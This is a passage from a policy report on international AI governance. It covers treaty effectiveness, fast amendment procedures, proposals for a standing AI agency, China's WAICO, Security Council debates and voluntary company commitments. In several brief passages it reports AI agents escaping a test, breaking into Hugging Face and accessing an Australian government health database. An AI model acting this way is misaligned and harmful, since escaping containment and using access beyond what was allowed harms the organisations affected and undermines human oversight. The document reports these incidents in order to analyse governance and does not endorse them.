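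### How far the evidence applies to AI

The review is less complete than people often make it sound. *Lessons for COP30*, an article on environmental treaties, describes it as an analysis of 250,000 agreements, but that is roughly how many treaties exist, and researchers have measured the effects of only a tiny fraction of them. Poirier and Hoffman themselves say that the quality and breadth of the evidence must improve.

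It is also hard to tell whether a treaty caused an effect, because countries choose which treaties to join. A treaty will look effective when it is not if governments join because they already meet its terms, and harmful when it is not if they join because they have a serious problem at home. *Experimentally Testing the Effectiveness of Human Rights Treaties* considers such obstacles so serious that scholars have turned to experiments instead. The result on enforcement has the same weakness, since governments may agree to sanctions mainly when they already mean to comply. In that case, adding sanctions to an AI treaty would not make reluctant governments more willing to comply.

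The review covered only treaties among more than two countries, so it left out bilateral arms control, such as the American-Soviet missile treaty of 1987, which is the closest precedent for an agreement between the United States and China. Transparency can deter cheating under a bilateral treaty because each side knows that the other can start building missiles again if it discovers a violation. By contrast, when dozens of governments report to a human rights committee, those with bad reports usually face no consequences.

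It is also very hard to measure whether a treaty has prevented a rare disaster. There was no nuclear war before the Non-Proliferation Treaty or since, so a statistical comparison cannot show whether the treaty prevented one. An AI treaty would face the same problem, and if it did prevent a catastrophe, critics could say there had never been any danger.

A treaty may also fail even if the measures in it work. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* separates the question of whether tobacco control policies reduce smoking from the question of whether a treaty was needed to get countries to adopt them. Many of these policies reduce smoking where countries adopt them, but that does not show that the treaty was necessary. Similarly, independent testing could make frontier models safer even if a treaty on testing did nothing to spread the practice.

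Studies of treaties found the largest effects when they measured from signature, much smaller effects from ratification, and none from entry into force. This is the most awkward finding for supporters of a binding treaty. Hoffman concludes that treaties work mainly by changing what governments regard as normal, not through their legal force. If so, a non-binding declaration negotiated just as seriously might achieve nearly as much. But some governments change their laws between signing and ratifying because the treaty will bind them, and studies that measure from ratification miss those changes.

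The review should make governments sceptical of a general AI treaty without penalties. Its findings are much less relevant to a narrow agreement between rivals who inspect each other and can retaliate. That kind of treaty also has the best case on other grounds.

### Whether a treaty could keep up

Even a well-designed treaty may arrive too late. *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health*, which draws on experience with tobacco, warns that negotiations may fail or produce an unworkable text, and that the costs come long before any benefits.

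| Agreement | Adopted | In force | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone convention | March 1985 | September 1988 | 3½ years |
| Montreal Protocol on ozone | September 1987 | January 1989 | 15 months |
| Adjustment to the Montreal Protocol | June 1990 | March 1991 | 8 months |
| Amendment to the Montreal Protocol | June 1990 | August 1992 | 25 months |
| Climate convention | May 1992 | March 1994 | 22 months |
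| Kyoto Protocol on climate | December 1997 | February 2005 | 7 years |
| Amendment to the Kyoto Protocol | December 2012 | December 2020 | 8 years |
| Paris Agreement on climate | December 2015 | November 2016 | 11 months |
| Tobacco protocol on illicit trade | November 2012 | September 2018 | Nearly 6 years |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | May 2024 | Not by 23 October 2026 | More than 2 years so far |

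The climate convention left binding cuts in emissions to later agreements. The Kyoto Protocol set such cuts for industrialised countries, but it could take effect only when countries responsible for 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions had ratified it. After the United States refused, the others had to wait until Russia ratified it in late 2004. In 2012 governments agreed on an amendment with new cuts for 2013 to 2020. States had to accept the amendment one by one, and it entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered.

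A limit on AI training would be of little use if it took as long to enter into force as the Kyoto Protocol, which took seven years. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that once needed 10²⁶ operations would need only about 5 × 10²² after seven years.

The Montreal Protocol is a much better model because its parties can tighten existing limits without ratifying the change. In 1987 they agreed to halve their use of certain chlorofluorocarbons, chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans, by about the end of the 1990s. When they met in London in 1990, the scientific evidence looked worse, so they decided to phase out the chemicals by 2000. This "adjustment" bound every party eight months later. At the same meeting they added new chemicals to the protocol, which required a full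 amendment that took 25 months to take effect. In 1992 they brought the deadline for industrialised countries forward again, to 1996. *Lessons for COP30*, which is otherwise pessimistic about environmental treaties, credits the protocol with phasing out 98 per cent of ozone-depleting substances.

The protocol also restricts trade in the chemicals with countries outside it, which fits Hoffman's finding on enforcement. But it had advantages that an AI treaty would lack. Chemical companies could develop and sell substitutes. A frontier developer that stopped training could keep selling its current models, but would have no substitute for the next one.

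An AI treaty could copy the adjustment procedure by putting its limit on training computation in an annex, which the parties would review every year after the UN's scientific panel had reported. Even the eight months that the London adjustments took would be rather slow, since by then developers would need only half as many operations to train an equally capable model, but the parties could shorten this to a few weeks. They would still need an amendment if new models gained dangerous abilities mainly by using more computing power to answer questions, because a limit on training would miss those models however low it was.

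The rules of a fast procedure also determine which parties can be overruled. Under the original Montreal rule, if consensus failed, two thirds of the parties could tighten a limit, provided they accounted for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals. If an AI treaty used shares of computing power instead, the United States, with about 75 per cent of the power in the largest known AI supercomputers, could block any change. China, with 15 per cent, could be outvoted by the other parties and would probably not accept such a rule.

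Scher and colleagues would instead give each country a veto. In an emergency, the head of their proposed technical body could tighten a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it. This arrangement suits two countries that fear the same thing, but a country that wanted to keep racing could withhold its approval and let the tighter limit lapse.

How soon a treaty can take effect depends on what it is for. A duty to warn others about AI dangers could begin with a handful of states, as the 1986 convention on nuclear accidents did, but a limit on AI training would need both the United States and China from the start, because neither would limit its own training without the other. An American president can avoid the two-thirds vote in the Senate by joining through an executive agreement, which still binds the country under international law,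 but the next president can leave just as easily. The United States joined the Paris Agreement this way in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

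## Arguments for and against a standing agency

A treaty that limits AI training would need people to read the declarations, visit data centres and propose a new limit each year. Governments could employ them in a standing agency. Most proposals would also give the agency other work, such as setting standards and testing models. The case for a standing agency depends on four premises: the work is continuous and needs experts, rival governments will not trust each other's findings, one body does the work better than several, and the agency can stay competent and independent. A government might accept the first premise and still prefer to employ the experts itself.

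### The proposals of 2023

In May 2023 three leaders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than human experts. Their agency would cover projects above a threshold of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards and restrict the release of a model. That last power goes beyond those of the IAEA, whose inspectors can report that a country has broken its agreement but cannot close a reactor. A month later António Guterres said he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, though only member states could create one.

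That July, Lewis Ho and ten co-authors divided the idea into four models in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, but left open whether any was workable.

| Model | Main task | Main difficulty | Closest body in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build expert agreement on opportunities and risks | Thin evidence and political pressure | UN scientific panel; International AI Safety Report |
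| Advanced AI Governance Organisation | Set standards, help countries adopt them and perhaps check compliance | Fast-changing technology and reluctant states | None that checks compliance |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Develop or buy advanced AI and share access to it | Spreading dangerous abilities along with useful ones | World AI Cooperation Organization, in part |
| AI Safety Project | Give leading researchers computing power and access to models | Drawing safety researchers away from developers | None on a comparable scale |

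Only the Governance Organisation resembles what OpenAI's leaders had in mind. The Safety Project would need a lot of money but very little authority, since no state would have to accept inspections or change its laws. So far, governments have set up the bodies that require the least from them.

### Why the UN Advisory Body did not recommend an agency

The UN AI Advisory Body considered an agency in its final report of September 2024 but decided against proposing one. Its members did not know whether AI would be mostly beneficial or catastrophic, and they were wary of how hard it would be in practice to build a large international institution. They preferred a network of smaller arrangements that governments could set up soon.

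*Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 report of the UN's advisory body on AI, recommends seven measures: a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, an exchange where standards bodies could compare their work, a network to train officials and researchers, a global fund, a framework for sharing data, and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. The office would link the other six and draw on existing UN bodies, but it would have no power to inspect anyone.

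The Advisory Body added that this judgement could change if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. States might then need an institution with powers to monitor, report, verify and enforce. Its possible thresholds included the prospect of AI systems that nobody could control or contain, the release of systems that nobody could trace to a person, company or state, and signs of emerging superintelligence. It also warned that a response might come too late if governments waited for the threat to appear.

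Some of these thresholds now look closer than they did in 2024. The UN's scientific panel has found no reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems, and OpenAI's agents have escaped from a test and broken into another company. But OpenAI eventually recognised the agents as its own, so the threshold of untraceable systems has probably not been reached. The thresholds are also too vague to trigger anything by themselves. Nobody is responsible for announcing that a threshold has been crossed, because the Advisory Body finished its work with the report and left the decision to member states.

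### What the Call for Control asks for

On 21 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission revived the idea of a new international institution. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), they asked companies to develop safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release. They asked governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

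The text does not use the word "binding" or mention a treaty, although some press reports described it as a call for binding international oversight. It does call for "mandatory" testing, but as part of protocols that companies are to develop, and it does not specify who would make the testing compulsory. A government that signed could meet its commitment on the institution by attending a few meetings on the subject.

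The wording on verification is also cautious. An institution could "enable" verification by approving measuring equipment, training inspectors or storing sealed records, while governments did the checking. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported that the body would "verify compliance", a much stronger power.

Convening states when an AI model crosses a danger threshold is the most original part of the proposal and the least developed. Suppose the threshold is the ability to attack a power grid without human help. Somebody would have to design a test for this, decide what result counts, and find out when a developer's model reaches it. If the model has not been released, the developer may be the only one who knows. The institution would therefore need a source of information before it could call a meeting, and the governments that attended would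 not have to agree on anything. Even so, a standing arrangement would save them from arguing during a crisis about where to meet and whom to invite.

The Call's signatories include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. Stanciuc, who counted 21 countries a day later, pointed out that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were missing. Britain, France and Japan signed the Paris Declaration seven weeks after the Call, but it puts no body in charge of its common framework. They may have stayed out of the Call because they object to a new institution, or simply because they preferred their own initiative.

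### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China has meanwhile started its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Eight more followed within weeks, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). SESEC's list of signatories includes Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Serbia, but no G7 country. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa also signed the Call for Control, so at least three governments see no conflict between it and WAICO.

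WAICO is based on a treaty, which makes it a full intergovernmental organisation. The treaty needs only three ratifications to enter into force. Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026) reported on 9 November that China had been the first to ratify, in early November, and that its foreign ministry counted 38 founding members and promised to get the organisation running. The treaty was therefore almost certainly not yet in force at that date, and calling the signatories "members" was premature.

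Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, describes the WAICO agreement article by article. WAICO may work only on civilian AI. Its functions are to match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, train people, encourage open-source development and align national strategies, rules and technical standards. Addressing AI risks is one of its four stated purposes, but none of the functions Magliveras lists involves inspecting a developer, verifying a commitment or responding to an emergency. WAICO has a clear mandate for only one of the four functions that concern risk, harmonisation.

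A Council of all WAICO members will take decisions, and a Secretariat in Shanghai will carry them out. The Council needs two thirds of the members for a quorum and must first try to reach consensus. If it fails, two thirds of those present and voting can decide. With 38 members, the quorum would be 26, and if only 26 attended, 18 votes could carry a decision even if every other member opposed it. China would have no veto, though as host and the strongest AI power among the signatories it will surely have more influence than its one vote gives it. If WAICO began with only three members, two would be a quorum, and both would have to agree to any decision. A member that disliked the result could leave with a year's notice.

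Observers disagree about how much WAICO matters. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), Michael Caster of the human rights group ARTICLE 19 argues that it will help make China's state-centred approach to AI seem normal, partly by training officials who then promote it elsewhere. Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at CEIAS, sees WAICO mostly as a way to group projects that China already runs with individual countries. She expects Chinese norms to spread more through Chinese models and infrastructure than through documents. Blablová's reading fits the agreement better, because the most concrete tasks it sets out involve supplying technology. Caster's concern will become more pressing if the Council begins adopting common standards.

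For now, WAICO is not the agency that advocates of global monitoring want. It may well help countries that lack engineers and computing power, and it could make Chinese models safer if members insisted on good tests before adopting them. But it cannot settle a dispute between China and the United States while only one of them is a member.

### Whether the work needs permanent staff

The need for permanent staff is clearest for emergencies. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes nearly five people working 35-hour weeks, so a warning desk with three people on duty at all times would need about 17 staff, allowing for holidays and illness. Monitoring also has to continue between meetings, because the value of an incident report depends on someone having kept the earlier ones. Scientific assessment and standard-setting have quieter periods, but an expert who returns to AI after a year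 away has a lot to catch up on.

One objection to a standing agency is that permanent staff do not require a new organisation. National AI institutes already employ people who can test frontier models, and they could lend some of them to a common team.

Borrowed staff are less dependable, however, because their home government can recall them or change their priorities, and the rest of the team can do little about it. The American institute's absence from the joint tests of July 2025 is an example. An agency that pays its own staff can keep a project going after one government loses interest, but so can an existing international organisation if its members give it earmarked money for several years. The need for continuous work therefore supports paying for permanent posts much more strongly than it supports creating a new agency.

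### Whether rivals would believe an agency

An agency that belongs to no single government can contradict a powerful government. In March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, told the Security Council that documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic. The American government had given the agency those documents as evidence. An American official who reached the same conclusion would have had trouble announcing it, and other countries would have doubted an Iraqi denial.

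ElBaradei was right, but the United States led an invasion of Iraq less than two weeks after his report. Governments can ignore an independent finding or deny that it is independent. When investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) concluded in 2020 that Syria's air force had used chemical weapons, Syria and its ally Russia rejected the report. A Chinese or American government accused of hiding a training run would probably react the same way.

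Still, an agency's findings also inform governments other than the one accused. In April 2021 the OPCW's members voted by 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's voting rights. Most of those 87 countries could not investigate a chemical attack themselves, and without the OPCW they would have had to choose between American and Russian accounts. An agency for AI could do the same for countries deciding whether to keep buying a developer's models after a rival government calls them dangerous.

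If the purpose is only to reassure the United States and China, a global organisation may be a hindrance, since each would worry about what 190 other governments might learn. The two countries could instead create a joint agency, as Argentina and Brazil did in 1991 after both had run secretive nuclear programmes. That agency's Argentine inspectors check Brazilian sites, and its Brazilian inspectors check Argentine ones. The agency provides common methods and records, while each country relies on its own people to look for cheating. However, Argentina and Brazil had already decided to end their nuclear rivalry when they created the agency, and the United States and China have made no such decision about AI.

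### One institution or several

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) draws on the history of other international regimes to examine whether AI needs a single central organisation. It finds that efficiency and political power are arguments for one.

Efficiency matters most to small countries. A foreign ministry with two officials for AI could have sent them in 2026 to the Global Dialogue in Geneva, the Bridgetown summit and many meetings on standards, and it would still have had no seat in the network of AI institutes. If one organisation did this work, the same two officials could follow most of it. An agency gains political power by providing things its members want to keep. If a single body issued warnings, ran training and certified evaluators, a government would lose all of these by leaving. It would lose much less by leaving one of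 several smaller bodies.

Cihon and colleagues warn, however, that a central institution could be slow and brittle. A badly designed decision rule in a single organisation can hold up all its members at once, as happened with appeals at the World Trade Organization. The rules for a central AI body might also outlast the kind of AI they were written for. Wide participation is also hard to combine with strict rules, they argue, because strict inspections would keep many countries out, while rules mild enough for everyone would do little about the risks.

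Robert Keohane and David Victor argued in a 2011 article on climate change that a loose group of institutions can adapt better than a single regime, because states can move ahead on one problem without waiting for agreement on the rest. Separate bodies can also correct each other. In 2009 Germany and other countries founded the International Renewable Energy Agency, partly because they thought the existing International Energy Agency paid too little attention to wind and solar power, and this gave governments a second source of analysis. Similarly, an AI organisation that underestimated a danger would be easier to challenge if another body had the staff to study the danger.

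Several bodies can also work against each other. The ozone treaty led manufacturers to replace chlorofluorocarbons with hydrofluorocarbons, which do not harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases that another treaty was trying to reduce. Governments did not agree to phase down hydrofluorocarbons under the ozone treaty until 2016. A similar conflict could easily arise over AI. WAICO is supposed to encourage open-source development, which lets anyone download and alter a model. The institution in the Call for Control might want to keep the same model off the market until independent testers had examined it. Developers could then follow whichever body suited them.

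The case for centralising work in a standing agency depends on the function. Two conflicting scientific reports can show a minister how uncertain the evidence is, and competing test methods may reveal each other's faults. But contradictory advice from two emergency desks during the same incident does harm, and chips are easier to hide when they are tracked in two separate inventories. Governments should centralise work where everybody has to act on the same answer and tolerate duplication elsewhere. This means coordinating existing bodies before merging them, and Cihon and colleagues sensibly recommend monitoring whether such a scattered arrangement is "self-organising or simply inadequate".

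### What it would cost to test every frontier model

The UK AI Security Institute gives a rough idea of what a competent agency would need. In 2025 it had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It had tested over 30 advanced models since late 2023, or about 15 a year. It also does research and gives grants, so assuming that half its budget and 50 of its technical staff went on testing, each model would cost about £2.2 million and take about 3.3 person-years of technical work.

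Suppose a world agency had to test every new frontier model for all its members. If 15 developers each released four new models or major updates every year, the agency would have 60 to test a year.

| Task | Cost per year | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Test 60 models to the British standard | £132 million | 200 |
| Repeat the safeguard tests in 20 languages, adding half as much again | £66 million | 100 |
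| Explain the results to 190 governments, with one adviser for every two | £14 million | 95 |
| Total | £212 million | 395 |

This is more than three times the British institute's budget and roughly half the IAEA's regular budget. The estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. Testing only the 15 most capable models would reduce the cost in the first row by three quarters, while testing internal models during training could cost several times more. On the UN's scale of contributions, the United States would pay 22 per cent, or about £47 million, and the poorest countries about £2,100 each, amounts that governments can afford.

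A cheaper agency could leave the first round of tests to national institutes and repeat a fifth of them. Based on British costs, twelve repeat tests would require about £26 million and 40 staff. If the agency chose the models without notice, a national institute that went easy on its own country's developers would know that outsiders might check its work. The agency would also need a right of access to those models, because without one it could have nothing new to test.

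### Keeping experts and keeping independence

The price of computing power would limit what an agency could do with such a budget. At $2.50 an hour per chip, renting 1,000 AI chips for a year, enough for a great many tests, costs about $22 million. Repeating a single training run of 10²⁶ operations, with 29,000 chips for 100 days, would cost about $174 million at the same price. The agency could therefore examine finished models but could not train comparable ones to study how dangerous abilities develop, unless a developer or member government gave it time on their machines.

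A standing agency would struggle to match the salaries that AI developers pay. A senior specialist on the UN's common pay scale earns perhaps $200,000 a year, tax-free, in an expensive city such as Geneva. In 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million. Those were extreme cases, but ordinary researchers at frontier developers also earn several times what a public body can offer. Agency staff who expect to join a developer later may hesitate to write a damaging report about it.

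An agency could still recruit researchers without matching developers' salaries. The British institute has hired from leading developers at civil service rates, partly because some researchers care about safety and want to see models from more than one company. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, an intergovernmental organisation that European states founded in the 1970s, has its own supercomputer and produces some of the world's best weather forecasts. Few of its members could match it alone. Like the Centre, an AI agency could set salaries independently of the UN pay scale. It could hire researchers for terms of four or five years, since their knowledge of frontier models would date quickly. It should also stop them from taking a job with a developer they have just assessed. The agency would be at a disadvantage compared with weather forecasters, because private companies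 own the models it would study.

Accepting help from developers would save an agency money but somewhat reduce trust in it. According to Magliveras, WAICO's agreement allows contributions from companies if the Council approves them and they do not distort the organisation's purposes. An agency that tests models would need a stricter rule. If a developer supplied free computing power worth a tenth of the budget, the agency's director would have to consider the risk of losing that support before publishing a bad result. The agency would have to rely on developers for access to their models, but its members could pay for everything else.

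Governments are at least as great a threat to independence as companies. In April 2002 the United States persuaded the OPCW's members to dismiss its director-general, José Bustani, in the middle of his term. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him damages, but he did not get his job back. A fixed term and a list of narrow grounds for dismissal would give the head of an AI agency some protection. Compulsory contributions would also help, because a government could not cut off funding whenever it disliked a finding.

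No such rule can stop a member from leaving. In January 2025 the United States, the largest government donor to the World Health Organization, announced that it was withdrawing, and the organisation then cut its planned budget for the next two years by about a fifth. If the United States left an AI agency, the agency would lose both funding and the cooperation of the government with authority over most of the leading developers.

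## Relying on national law and voluntary cooperation, and who has to take part

The American government says there should not be a global AI agency. Other governments and many companies share some of its reasons, and the case against new global institutions is stronger than their supporters usually admit.

### The case for leaving AI to national governments

A national government can demand a developer's documents, fine it and take it to court, but no international body has these powers over a company. Nearly all frontier developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, so those two governments already have power over most of the firms that matter. California sued OpenAI four months after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. An international agency would have had to ask the US government for help, and might not have received a reply yet.

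Rules made early may also be wrong. In the 1990s the American government treated strong encryption as a weapon and let companies export only software with short keys, which its spies could break. It dropped most of these limits by 2000, but many websites continued to support the weak keys. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could make modern browsers use them. The American government could change its own rules, but if a treaty had required short keys everywhere, dozens of governments would have had to agree on the correction.

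The EU's AI Act had a similar near miss. The European Commission's first draft, in April 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out 19 months later, and legislators could still rewrite the bill because they had not yet passed it.

A global body could also delay useful technology. Suppose a new model would help hospitals save 1,000 lives a month, and a global review delays it by six months. The delay would mean 6,000 more deaths. If the review has a 1 in 100 chance of preventing an accident that would kill a million people, it saves 10,000 lives on average and is worth the wait, but at 1 in 1,000 it saves only 1,000 and is not. Nobody can measure that chance. National regulators face the same problem, but if one country is too cautious, people can compare it with a less cautious one, which they could not do under a single global review.

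A global body has to admit governments that other members distrust. Interpol sends police forces around the world requests to arrest fugitives, and Russia and several other governments have used these requests to pursue critics in exile. An AI agency that collected reports of unfixed weaknesses in AI systems would hold information that a hostile member's intelligence service would want.

These are good arguments against a world regulator that approves every model, but they have little force against a scientific panel or a common test format, because neither can block a release. The argument from national power also assumes that the home government wants to use its power. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's people, so if an AI disaster harmed people everywhere equally, a government that counted only American losses would ignore about 96 per cent of the damage. American companies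 and the American treasury would receive much of the profit from taking the risk.

Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) recommend strengthening the existing bodies and the links between them rather than creating a new global institution, because they expect rivalry between states, badly functioning institutions and disagreement over priorities to prevent substantial cooperation. This is realistic, but it would not give any of those bodies access to a laboratory whose government objects.

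### What governments told the Security Council

On 23 September 2026, the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France, which held the Council presidency, convened it during the General Assembly's busiest week. AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the Assembly, up from five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). On the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

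Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reported him as saying that worries about control did not justify pausing development or constraining it with new global structures. He also said that the United States wanted its allies to share in the benefits. According to the Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*, he took much the same position at the Council a year earlier. President Donald Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Gold's *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (2026) contrasted this position even with that of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

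The administration had set out its alternative on 25 June, at a Washington summit of Pax Silica, its partnership with other countries on AI and its supply chains. Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that Christopher Landau, the deputy secretary of state, said, "We must dispel the myth of AI global governance", and named both the UN and China's new organisation in Shanghai. His colleague Jacob Helberg presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity, which calls for governments to treat AI more as a source of growth than as something to restrict. Landau said that over 20 countries supported the initiative. The United States is therefore willing to agree on AI policy with other governments if it can choose which ones take part.

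China's ambassador, Fu Cong, supported global governance but defined it in a way that suits China. According to Xinhua, he wanted the UN to be the main channel, with a widely accepted global framework and a greater voice for developing countries. He also said that every country has the right to choose its own AI products and warned against exclusive groups that force others to take sides, which was clearly aimed at American pressure on other countries to avoid Chinese technology. Fu asked for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, but he did not propose inspecting developers. At the Council in November, he again asked governments not to stretch the idea of national security too far (Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026)).

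France wanted states to write common rules within the UN and build a global system of oversight. Russia's deputy ambassador answered that each state should decide on its own controls, and that any dialogue must be between governments and proceed by consensus, Xinhua reported.

These differences matter because the Security Council is the only UN body that can impose a legal duty on all members at once, without a treaty or ratification. In 2004, its resolution 1540 required every state to outlaw the transfer of weapons of mass destruction to terrorists and other private groups. The Council could in principle also require every state to regulate AI models that help people make such weapons. But any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution, and the United States and Russia would probably both object to this one.

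### Britain's plan for the G20

Britain wants to use a smaller forum, the G20, which it will chair in 2027. The group consists of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the General Assembly that he would use the presidency to seek common global principles and standards that provide "transparency and access", as B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026) reported in Danish. He offered Britain as an "honest broker", citing its alliance with the United States and its work with China, India and Brazil (Teknisk Ukeblad's *Burnham*).

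By 30 November the plan was called the Manchester Compact and had four "guardrails". People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be confident that AI is doing good and is out of the hands of "bad actors". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) adds that the UK AI Security Institute will publish proposed standards before the G20 summit in Miami and offer its expertise to other countries. A minister told Parliament that full details of the G20 priorities would come after the summit (Hansard).

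The first three guardrails could become real duties if someone specified what a developer must show, to whom and by when, but the fourth is closer to a hope. The G20's advantage is that its members include the United States and China, neither of which signed the Paris Declaration in November. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain needs the support of both countries. Both will have to agree on the wording, so the compact may be no firmer than the United States will accept. Even a vague text could be useful if it committed officials to specific follow-up work. The Financial Stability Board grew out of a G20 summit in this way.

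### What the experts and companies asked for

Four people from outside government addressed the Council. They all thought AI needed more international cooperation, but they asked for quite different things.

| Speaker | Main requests | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel | Licences for frontier AI; shared incident reporting; agreements that promote AI which is safe by design | Developers' home governments first |
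| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Common standards for measuring capabilities and risks; secure channels for sharing weaknesses and threats | Governments and companies, mostly willingly |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Narrow bans that every state can support; ways to verify commitments; notice of incidents that affect global security | Rival governments, which would have to admit each other's checks |
| Clément Delangue, Hugging Face | Compulsory sharing of complete records of what agents did; more open-source AI | Developers, which would have to reveal how their agents work |

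Altman's requests would burden his company the least. He went further in principle, saying that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that those systems can be aligned, monitored and kept safe. If OpenAI took that literally, it might have to stop some of its work, because the UN's scientific panel has found no reliable way to control highly autonomous systems. Altman also said that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone (BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026)).

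Amodei's example of a narrow ban was one on using AI to develop biological weapons. States could agree on this easily because they have already agreed to most of it. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its parties to develop such weapons by any method, and resolution 1540 covers private groups. But the convention has no inspectors, and negotiations to add verification collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. The verification Amodei asked for would therefore add much more than the ban.

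Delangue wanted more openness partly because he saw the greatest danger in unequal access to AI, for instance between attackers and defenders. Openness could conflict with Bengio's licences, because a regulator can withdraw a licence from a company that runs a model on its own servers but cannot recall an open model that thousands of people have downloaded.

Bengio also rejected the companies' claim that competition prevents them from slowing down. "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can," he said (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). He is right that nobody forces a company to race, but one that slows down alone may lose its place to a less careful rival.

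### Whether companies keep voluntary promises

In July 2023, seven American companies made eight promises to the White House, including testing models before release and protecting model weights from theft. Nine more companies joined over the next year. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues checked how far all 16 had kept these promises. They scored the companies using a detailed guide based on the promises, giving credit for conduct they could confirm from public information.

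The average score was 52 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent. Companies did worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17 per cent. Eleven companies scored zero there, so the other five must have averaged about 54 per cent. A company with good security could have scored zero because it disclosed nothing about it. Outsiders cannot tell such a company from one that left its models unguarded, so the promise gave the public little assurance.

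At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025, and to say when a risk would be too great for them to continue. Four more signed later. By the end of 2025, 12 of the 20 had published a framework. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored these 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. Hardly any company had set a numerical limit on acceptable risk or said which capabilities would make it pause development.

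SaferAI scores companies' written policies, not their behaviour, and its criteria are demanding. A company could score badly and still test its models carefully. But a company that combined the best existing practices from all 12 frameworks would have scored 52 per cent, so much of the shortfall was in areas where at least one competitor's framework already did better.

Nobody had the authority to decide whether a company had broken its commitments. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 but did not publish safety information about it until weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the commitments it made in Seoul. The company replied that it was keeping them, and the dispute ended there.

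Older industries have had similar trouble with voluntary programmes. American chemical companies adopted a safety programme called Responsible Care after gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that members were reducing their pollution more slowly than comparable firms outside the programme. They suspected that poor performers had joined to improve their image, since the programme did not penalise members that did nothing.

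None of these studies shows what AI companies would have done without their promises. The promises did give legislators something to build on, and voluntary pledges seem to be most useful as a basis for legislation. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, which is close to what companies promised in Seoul, but the law adds a fine for violations.

### How far national laws reach abroad

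If voluntary promises are not enough, a few strong national laws might protect everyone. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, so a developer with sales of $40 billion could owe $1.2 billion.

The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the spread of European rules beyond Europe the "Brussels effect". A company may follow a European rule everywhere because it is cheaper to make one product than two, or another government may copy the rule into its own law. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung predicted that at least some of the Act's rules would spread in both ways.

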